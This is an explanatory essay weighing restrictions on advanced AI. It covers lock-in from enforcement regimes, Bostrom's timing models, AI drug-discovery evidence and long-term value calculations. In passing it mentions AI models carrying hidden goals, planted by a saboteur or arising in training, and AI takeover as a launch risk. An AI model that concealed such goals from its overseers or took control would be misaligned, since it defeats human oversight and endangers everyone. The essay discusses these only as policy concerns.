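# Restricting advanced AI: the risk of permanent lock-in and the cost of delayed benefits

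## The decision and the terms it needs

Restrictions on advanced AI are rules or decisions that slow, limit or stop the building and use of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their supporters want time to make the technology safe before the world depends on it. But delay also means that people who would have gained from the technology wait longer for it, and some of them die before it arrives. A less familiar worry is that the bodies enforcing a restriction will outlast the reason for it, or even become a permanent system of control.

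Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence, the target of most proposed bans, far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if everyone survived it, so the risk of permanent control should be weighed alongside the risk of extinction.

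A pause is a halt, meant to be temporary, in building or deploying more capable AI. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, reports that the participants could not agree on what they meant by the word. Any pause of more than a few months probably needs a control regime, meaning the rules and enforcing bodies that determine who may build or deploy advanced AI, and when.

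### Now, later or not at all

A company, a government or a group of states can restrict advanced AI now, restrict it later, or let it proceed. Restricting it later still takes work today, because a government cannot quickly stop AI development it has no way to detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes an "off switch". This is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work worldwide, built in advance so that states can use it if they decide to.

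People disagree about how long to wait before restricting advanced AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), advises against merely keeping open the option to restrict it later. It argues that matters are already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom leans toward waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that a month of safety work achieves the most once researchers have the actual system to study, and that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

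An early pause can also create an overhang, in which computing power or methods accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose calculates that if chips keep doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, a ten-year pause in training would leave developers with hardware that has sixteen times the performance per dollar. This objection is strongest against pauses that don't restrict chip development.

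### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. One example is the side of the road a country drives on. Britain could have ended up on the right and France on the left, but each country kept its side once its roads, cars and habits had adapted to it. Path-dependent outcomes need not be permanent, since Sweden switched sides in 1967.

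Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares the present to molten glass. Joshua Stein, reviewing the book, identifies this as its central metaphor. A glassblower can shape hot glass into a bowl, a bottle or a lamp, but once it cools she can do little except polish or break it.

MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he adopts a formal definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman and notes that no sharp line separates lock-in from strong path dependence. A society can be locked in even if it still changes or someone has the power to change it. The cases that worry him most include rulers who could reform their state at any time but never will. Lock-in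 can also be good, as in a world that had permanently rejected slavery.

A ten-year moratorium on advanced AI that ends on schedule will still have lasting effects, such as different leading companies, different laws and perhaps a different balance of power between states. These effects are path dependence. The result is lock-in if the enforcers gain both the means and the desire to remain in place, or if the moratorium permanently prevents advanced AI.

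### Forms of restriction

The mildest form of pause needs no government involvement. A developer with a technical lead can use that lead to take extra precautions and still finish first. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and because nobody has to create an enforcement body. Such a pause cannot last long, though. He puts current leads at a few months, and the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were only weeks long.

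A government can instead issue licences that let developers proceed once they meet a safety standard. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill suggested one such condition for the United States. Each leading company would have to write down what its AI is supposed to do, then supply very good evidence that the model complies and has no hidden goal, whether planted by a saboteur or developed in training. Bostrom thinks that conditional permission may be better than an outright ban in theory, but that regulators would struggle to write the criteria precisely enough. Licensing would also amount to a ban if no known method could meet the standard.

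Under a national moratorium, a government forbids the work within its borders while other countries carry on. The moratorium can last longer than any company's pause, which also means it can last too long. Bostrom expects that danger to be greater if the moratorium comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it on practical grounds. He also warns that exemptions for national security would push AI work into the military, where outsiders see less of it.

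An international prohibition tries to close that gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one at MIRI, beginning with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors monitor any training run above 10²².
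- Owners must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, into a monitored facility.
- The parties hold a review conference every three years.
- A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may act to make sure it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models using more than ten times the agreement's training limit, so the agreement would shrink the largest training runs rather than hold them at their present scale.

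Bostrom sees a dilemma in enforcing any such ban. If enforcement is strict everywhere, no place is left where development could resume, and the ban may become permanent or gradually lead to a global totalitarian system. If enforcement is loose, the work continues in secret or in the least cooperative states.

The last form is a single authorised project, in which one body is allowed to build superintelligence and everyone else must stop. This restricts nearly everybody but does not pause development. One version is a US government project that aims to control AI development worldwide; another is a project that several states own together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of a bad lock-in as high for the US project and medium for an internationally coordinated halt. Those ratings are the judgement of a team that campaigns for the halt, but MacAskill, who has more sympathy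 for a multilateral project, shares the concern. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he warns that a single project could produce one extremely powerful entity, and that whoever controls superintelligence might become something like a world government.

### Why neither course is a safe baseline

Continuing AI development and stopping it both carry serious risks, so neither should be treated as the default that the other has to argue against. If development proceeds, people may lose control of the systems they build, or a few may use those systems to rule the rest. If it stops, people go on dying of age and disease, the dangers of existing AI and of other technologies remain, and somebody has to enforce the stop. Belrose places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies, while MIRI's governance team holds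 that the default course of AI development has an unacceptably high chance of ending in extinction. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering an operation that could kill him on the day, while the disease adds a little risk every day he puts it off. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the patient chooses only for himself, and launching superintelligence would risk everyone's lives, including those of people who would rather wait.

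### Two ways of counting people

On the person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the interests of people whose existence depends on our choice count too. The two views often support the same decision, but they can support different decisions about a ten-year delay.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 5 per cent. Suppose also that a successful launch brings medicine that would prevent nearly all the deaths that now occur. About 8.3 billion people are alive. Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day. At that rate, roughly 600 million people would die during the delay, nearly all of them alive today.

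If the launch happens now, the expected number of people alive today who reach the new medicine is about 7.5 billion (90 per cent of 8.3 billion). Waiting ten years lowers that number to about 7.3 billion (95 per cent of the 7.7 billion still alive), so the delay is a mistake on the person-affecting view. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the risk to about 3 per cent rather than 5.

The benefit of delay is much larger if future generations count. If the people who will live only if humanity survives number even a hundred times today's population, raising the chance of survival by five percentage points saves about 40 billion lives in expectation, far more than the 600 million deaths counted against the delay. But if the regime that enforces the ten-year delay has a 5 per cent chance of ending in something permanent and as bad as extinction, nearly all of that gain disappears.

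A recommendation about timing means little unless the reader knows which view it assumes. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which mostly favours short delays, adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

### What has to be estimated

Anyone judging a proposed restriction needs at least a rough figure for each of six quantities.

- Launch risk is the probability that deploying superintelligence at a given time causes a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom runs his models for starting values from 1 to 99 per cent.
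- The rate at which waiting lowers launch risk. In his simplest model the risk shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, so that a risk of 20 per cent, falling by a tenth annually, stands at about 7 per cent after ten years. He doubts that real progress would be so even.
- Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes while the world waits. For death alone Bostrom assumes 2.5 per cent a year, on the basis of 40 years of remaining life for the average person. That is about three times the share of the world's population that now dies each year, because it spreads the deaths of a lifetime evenly over the years.
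- Forgone benefits, or the opportunity cost of delay, are the benefits lost because a technology arrives later than it could have. Longer life is the largest item in Bostrom's account, and better health and greater wealth in the meantime come on top.
- Regime lock-in risk is the probability that a control regime itself leads to a permanently bad outcome.
- The lock-in risk of proceeding is the probability that fast deployment lets some person, company or state take permanent control. (A takeover by the AI itself belongs under launch risk, or it would count twice.)

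People who argue about restrictions often leave out one of the last two, usually the one that weakens their case. MIRI's team rates both, and assigns the same medium risk of bad lock-in to the halt it prefers and to a world of light regulation.

Launch risk arises once, while background risk and forgone benefits accumulate with every year of waiting. Regime lock-in risk depends heavily on which form of restriction a government picks.

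### The main camps

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly doom humanity. They want a global ban, and Article I of their draft treaty would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". Bostrom would move quickly to build AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Belrose and the researcher Matthew Barnett oppose long pauses. Belrose doubts that states would ever agree on a real one, and fears that the machinery to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She refers readers to Barnett on that danger. MacAskill wants to keep options open by having major laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, and by slowing the "intelligence explosion" (the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research). However, he told 80,000 Hours that the pause campaigns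 he had seen seemed counterproductive.

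## Estimating what a delay costs people alive today

If superintelligence could cure nearly everything, each day of delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented. The upper limit is the 170,000 daily deaths from all causes that Bostrom counts, or about 62 million a year. How many of those deaths a restriction on AI would cause depends on how much superintelligence could do about ageing and how much medicine would achieve without it.

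### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares how long people alive today can expect to live if superintelligence is launched immediately and if it is never launched. He assumes that the average person has another 40 years without superintelligence, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the world's median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent. At that risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

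Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. The general condition also takes account of how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. A person who faces a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x)·q₁/m₁. Comparing the two values and rearranging gives the condition. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and q₀ = q₁, the break-even risk is again 97 per cent.

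If medicine improved but ageing remained unsolved, remaining life expectancy might rise only from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk would then be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the 97 per cent also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. He drops that assumption in his later models, where his middle case discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. He also sets risk aversion at a value typical of health economics. Putting these numbers into the go/no-go comparison one at a time gives the following break-even risks.

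| Assumption | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Risk aversion | 93% | 26% |

(For discounting, add 0.03 to both m₀ and m₁. For risk aversion, raise the ratio 40/1,400 or 40/60 to the power 0.74.)

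A modest discount rate cuts the headline figure by more than half. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to care less about one's own later years, but most people are certainly more cautious than the plain model assumes. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which the plain model treats as an even bet. His adjustment for risk aversion is too small to fix this, since it would still make doubling one's remaining life worth a 39 per cent risk of immediate death.

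The model also assumes that after a launch, either everyone dies or everyone lives long and well. It leaves out the possibility that people survive under a permanent tyranny, unless one lowers q₁ to account for it.

### Age, illness and poverty

If success means 1,400 years of life, age hardly affects the break-even risk, which is 99 per cent for someone with nine expected years left and 96 per cent for someone with sixty. If success means only 20 extra years, the first person should accept a risk of up to 69 per cent and the second up to 25 per cent.

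Age matters more when the choice is between launching now and launching later. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay. For someone with nine expected years left, the chance is about two in three if the yearly risk stays constant. Serious illness also raises the chance, at any age.

Poverty affects the estimate mainly by lowering people's quality of life. People whose lives are hard now have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries don't have more time to wait, even though they are younger on average, because their lives are shorter. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is narrower, but it still favours the rich.

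Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom concludes that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor all have reason to want it sooner. But if the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get priority and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom rejects that measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50, and it is hard to see why the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim to it.

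Bostrom gives more attention to what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, the old gain little from a launch and the young could lose a great deal, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom thinks people undervalue late years because they now come with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

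The argument from poverty also assumes that the poor would get the new medicine promptly, and Bostrom's paper leaves out how benefits would be shared between countries. The poorest might wait decades to benefit from a successful launch, even though a failed one would kill people in every country at once. If a treatment that raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years reached the poorest 20 years late, their break-even risk would fall from 33 to about 23 per cent.

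### Objections to the calculation

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Critics used this against him, arguing that if only average life expectancy matters, killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live 1,400 years is exactly as good as taking a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Almost everybody would call the killing monstrous, but the gamble looks worse, if anything, because the killing would at least leave about 250 million survivors who could have descendants.

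He has since answered that 97 per cent is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not a risk he calls acceptable. He also suggests that setting out to kill people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the expected deaths are the same. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. His clarification of the 97 per cent figure is fair. The moral distinction is a better defence for a government that declines to restrict AI than for a company that launches the system, since launching is itself an act.

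Another objection is that people care about more than their own years. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want an earlier one for their parents' sake. But this covers only people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that he cares about future generations and that the calculation gives this no weight. He guesses, plausibly, that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

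People can care less about future generations than about those alive today without being indifferent to extinction, so falling birth rates and the small place of the distant future in politics don't establish such indifference. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years they have left. If a successful launch would give them 60 remaining years instead, their break-even risk falls from 33 to 20 per cent. If it would give them 1,400, their break-even risk falls only from 97 to 94 per cent, because the promised lifespan outweighs nearly everything else.

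Consent is the hardest problem for Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about it, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss who should decide. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has since said that one can work out how a choice affects people's interests without settling who ought to make it, as a doctor might do for a patient. That is true, though it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. But Häggström doesn't account for the risk of death that a restriction would impose on old and sick people who may not have agreed to wait. Still, most people would survive a ten-year delay and could choose again afterwards, while nobody would survive a failed launch.

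Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving readers with a bold claim while being ready to defend only a modest one. If anyone calls the paper reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. The paper does state that it supports no particular policy, but it ends by summing up its findings in a slogan about moving fast and then slowing down, which will be repeated more often than the disclaimer. Anyone who cites the 97 per cent in a policy debate should state the assumptions with it.

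### What AI short of superintelligence does for medicine

The go/no-go model estimates what people would lose under a permanent ban if life expectancy otherwise stayed the same. Most proposed restrictions would leave existing AI in use, and many would also allow specialised systems that do one job, such as designing drug molecules. If those systems can deliver part of the medical benefit, people would lose less from a restriction than the model implies.

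Drug development shows where AI has saved time so far. Bringing a drug to patients can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures quoted in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Trials in people take up much of that time. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in large groups.

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further than most AI-designed drugs. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the work before human trials at about 18 months, against the usual four to five years. Phase I began in 2021, but Phase III did not begin until September 2026, when Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a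 trial of 320 patients, each treated for a year. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

AI saved about three years before the trials, and the trials will take eight or nine. Half of patients with this disease die within three to four years of diagnosis. A typical patient diagnosed on the day Phase III began will die at about the time regulators could approve the drug.

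AI could help more by reducing the number of drugs that fail. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve only about 12 per cent of drug candidates, a rate that has barely changed in decades. AI-discovered molecules have passed Phase I 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the historical average, but only about 40 per cent have passed Phase II, which is typical. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that AI is good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which Phase I tests, but is not yet better at predicting whether hitting a given target will help the patient, which Phase II tests. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* note that most AI programmes work on familiar biology, where safety problems are rarer, so even the Phase I result may overstate AI's advantage.

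Some counts are more favourable to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase II success rate of 45 per cent for AI-focused companies, against 29 per cent for the whole industry, but this compares a few young companies with everyone else. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, though its sample is also small. It compares small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, and includes only programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. The AI group passed Phase I 75 per cent of the time, far more often than its peers, but did no better in Phase II.

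None of this has yet sped up drug development overall. Roland reports that total development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly because enrolment was slow, and companies left longer gaps between them. By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which Takeda expects a decision in early 2027. Its developers combined machine learning with physics simulations, so people dispute whether AI discovered it. Because it treats a skin disease, even a great success would hardly reduce the 170,000 deaths a day.

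These results provide little evidence about the newest AI. Rentosertib entered human trials in 2021, so its design is older than any of today's leading models. Newer drug-design systems are too new to have a record in patients. Isomorphic Labs had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*. Better models may well identify better targets, but their drugs will still have to go through trials.

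Specialised AI may eventually shorten the trials as well. KSL describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates trials on virtual patients and correctly predicted five of six high-profile results in advance. Six predictions are too few to rule out luck. But some such simulations take a month or less, and US regulators have announced plans to speed up drug trials. A restriction aimed at superintelligence could allow all of this to continue, but a crude limit on computing power might interfere with it.

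Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from markers in the body, but nobody has shown that the drug makes people live longer. Nothing existing AI has delivered comes close to stopping ageing and raising life expectancy to 1,400 years. If that is possible at all, it may well need far more capable systems, and it is the part of the benefit that a restriction on superintelligence would most clearly postpone.

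Bostrom agrees that trials and roll-out would keep AI just short of AGI from cutting death rates quickly. He treats this as a reason not to wait long, since the world can't count on such AI to save many lives in the meantime. But trials and roll-out would also slow medicine from superintelligence, at least at first, unless governments waived the trials or the system could predict a drug's effects without them. Such predictions would need good computer models of patients. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, said at a meeting in Shanghai that researchers have good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

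### Counting what a delay really costs

Never launching would deprive all 8.3 billion people alive today of the new medicine. A ten-year delay would deprive only those who die in the meantime, about 620 million people or 7.5 per cent of the total. Everyone else would get it ten years later, after years of worse health and lower income than they would have had without the delay. People who quote the go/no-go model against a temporary pause often miss this difference and count a postponed benefit as one lost for ever.

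The need for trials doesn't reduce the harm from a delay. If a new treatment takes eight years to get from the laboratory to patients, discovering it a year later still means patients receive it a year later. Slow trials do make an immediate launch less valuable, because people would keep dying for years after it.

The other common error is to credit AI with progress that would have happened without it. Roland counts 79 new medicines that reached patients in 2025, when US regulators had not yet approved any AI-discovered drug. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, and superintelligence would still raise it only to 60, the break-even risk would fall from 33 to 17 per cent.

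A breakthrough against ageing would change the answer even more, as Bostrom says. He reckons that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than a ten-year wait carries now. He calculates how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date, but he never estimates how likely one is. This is a serious gap because the paper rests on the number of people dying while the world waits.

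Accounting for ordinary medical progress reduces the estimated loss from a ten-year delay. If other medicine, including any advances from the permitted AI, would save a fifth of the 620 million people who would otherwise die, about 500 million people would still die for lack of the new treatment. This assumes that the launch would have gone well and the treatment would have saved them all. The loss, averaged over everyone alive today, is a little over one year per person if the treatment would have given each of those 500 million people 20 more years, and more than 80 years if it would have given them 1,400. That difference depends almost entirely on whether superintelligence could stop ageing, which cannot be determined from any drug trial so far.

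## Estimating what a delay costs the long-term future

People who give weight to future generations often treat delay as very little loss, because a decade is very short compared with the millions of years humanity might last. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known case for this view, although it begins by arguing that delay is an enormous loss.

### Lives lost every second

Stars give out energy that nobody uses. A civilisation that had spread to them could use it to support people, so each year of delay reduces the total number of lives. Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars.

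Bostrom's higher estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. One star could power about 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. All the stars together could run 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, then a century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. His lower estimate assumes ordinary human bodies, with 10 billion people living around each star. In that case, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

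Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity settles space than about when, even though these figures seem to favor speed. Extinction would lose all of the possible future lives, while a delay loses only those that would have been lived during the wait. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of space settlement by more than decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

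To see where that number comes from, suppose that the future lasts T years at a steady value per year, and that humanity survives to enjoy it with probability p. A delay of d years raises that probability by Δp. Waiting breaks even when (p + Δp) × (T − d) equals p × T, which gives

d = T × Δp / (p + Δp)

If T, the length of humanity's future, is a billion years and survival is otherwise nearly certain, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. If the chance rises from 79 to 80 per cent, the limit is 12.5 million years. A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of survival by about one in 100 million. Even if humanity had only 10,000 years ahead of it, an improvement of one in a thousand would be enough.

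A delay of 10 million years would be as bad as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, but this is not a recommendation to wait that long. The comparison also holds only if waiting is safe. If the world faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from other causes in each year of waiting, a ten-year delay would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point, and that would matter a million times more than the ten years themselves.

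Bostrom's conclusion also supports restrictions less than people often assume. He tells utilitarians to minimise all existential risk, including any that a restriction creates. A control regime with a one in a thousand chance of becoming a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction would reduce the expected value of the long-term future as much as a million years of delay. On the impersonal view, the delay from a temporary restriction therefore loses almost none of that value, and whether the restriction is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether it lowers launch risk by more than it adds in background risk and regime lock-in risk.

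### Galaxies moving out of reach

In the calculation above, value builds up year by year. A civilisation might instead gather resources first and use them much later, in which case a delay would lose only the resources that move out of reach in the meantime. As the universe expands, distant galaxies recede until even light sent from Earth could never reach them.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, or roughly three galaxies out of some 20 billion still within reach. A ten-year pause would put about 30 galaxies out of reach, or two billionths of the total. By this estimate, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth about 50 million years of delay rather than 10 million. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since no one is choosing between pauses of those lengths.

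### Four assumptions behind the argument

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, objects that effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, lean too heavily on Bostrom's argument. He finds four assumptions in it:

- Value rises in proportion to resources, so that settling two equal galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
- Existing people are replaceable. If everyone alive died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work, nothing much would be lost.
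- A delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
- A benefit counts the same however far in the future it comes.

Barnett thinks that none of the four premises is overwhelmingly compelling, and that the argument is even weaker because it needs all of them. However, it depends on some more than others.

The proportionality assumption matters least. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, which should stay habitable for about another billion years. One percentage point of survival probability is then still worth a delay of 10 million years, because the calculation compares lengths of time and the number of galaxies cancels out. If value levels off as more people live, a slightly shorter future is hardly worse, so a delay does the future even less harm. Levelling off does, however, give the interests of people alive today more relative weight, because they are compared with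 a smaller total.

But even a fairly small future population can outweigh them. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay that cut launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent, waiting reduced the expected number of present people who reach the new medicine by about 0.2 billion. If each future life counts as much as one present person reaching the medicine, the five-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival outweighs that loss if survival would lead to more than 4 billion future lives, about half the number of people alive now.

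Replaceability is harder to accept, but people who reject it outright, as many will, can still favour the delay. If humanity lasted a million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. The delay in the example would still break even if each person alive today counted 25,000 times as much as each of those future people. This argument won't persuade someone who gives future people no weight. Barnett points out that moral views which put substantial weight on existing people often make delay itself look very risky. He cites a paper by the economist Chad Jones which suggests that a surprisingly high existential risk may be acceptable in exchange for getting AI sooner.

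Barnett argues most strongly against the assumption that a delay leaves later values unchanged. People who worry about AI usually say that human values are fragile, and that a small error in an AI's goals could ruin the future. If so, he argues, values could also go wrong through thousands of years of cultural and biological change. This is a serious objection because a change in values, like extinction, affects the whole future. If a delay left humanity with slightly worse values that made every later year 1 per cent less good, the loss would cancel the gain from raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

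Barnett mainly criticises very long pauses. Over a ten-year pause, most of the same people would still be in charge, and public argument might improve their values. The greater danger in a short pause is that enforcing it would damage political culture. Barnett's example is East Germany, whose people still vote for socialist politicians much more often than West Germans do, decades after communist rule ended. The example is mild, but he thinks distrust and corruption created by a harsh control regime could persist in the same way after the regime ended.

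Discounting would weaken the argument the most. If value loses a fixed percentage each year, a steady future of a billion years is worth no more than a much shorter one. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay. At 1 per cent it is worth one year, and at 3 per cent, the rate in Bostrom's middle case for people's own lives, about four months. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold under some discounting, but this is true only if the rate is very low or falls towards zero over time.

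In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives good reasons not to discount in this way. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and because later generations will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. People may prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, but experiments suggest they hardly care whether a benefit reaches someone else sooner or later.

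A better reason to give the distant future less weight is that humanity may not survive to see it. A constant 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction has the same effect on the calculation as a 0.1 per cent discount rate. Anyone who uses the billion-year figure therefore assumes that the yearly risk eventually drops to around one in a billion, perhaps because people have settled on many planets that no single disaster could reach. That assumption is very optimistic, but such a future can affect the estimate even if it is unlikely. If it has a 1 per cent chance of happening and humanity otherwise dies out soon, the expected length of the future is still about 10 million years, and one percentage point of survival is worth about 100,000 years of delay.

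### The area under the curve

Bostrom's calculation holds the value of each year constant. Ord's framework drops that assumption. He draws humanity's future as a curve that shows how much value humanity produces at each moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v(t) is the value per year at time t, τ is how long humanity lasts from now, and v̄ is the average value per year. Ord leaves open what counts as value. It could be total happiness or the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time, or it could include art and knowledge. It only has to be something one can add up over time, which rules out some theories, such as one where each extra person matters less as the number of people who have ever lived grows.

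Reducing existential risk makes it more likely that humanity gets the whole area under the curve. If the chance of survival goes from 80 to 81 per cent, the expected value of the future rises by 1.25 per cent, whether the future is long or short. Advancing progress instead moves the curve to the left, so that humanity reaches each level of value earlier, while a delay moves it to the right.

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) argues that whether speeding up progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. The end might come at a fixed date, for example when the Sun burns out or a large asteroid strikes. Or progress itself might cause it, as it would if people were bound to destroy themselves soon after inventing a certain weapon. In that case, faster progress would also make the end come sooner.

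Suppose, for example, that humanity has five decades left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and that a sixth would have been worth 6.

| Change | Value of each decade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress a decade earlier, end date fixed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress a decade earlier, end also a decade earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Progress a decade later, end date fixed | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
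| Progress a decade later, end also a decade later | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |

With a fixed end date, an advance swaps a decade at today's level for one at the highest level. If the end moves as well, humanity simply loses a decade at today's level and gets nothing in return. For a small advance of δt years, Ord's general formulas are

- fixed end: change in value ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × δt
- moving end: change in value ≈ −v₀ × δt

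where v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ the value per year at the end. A delay reverses the signs.

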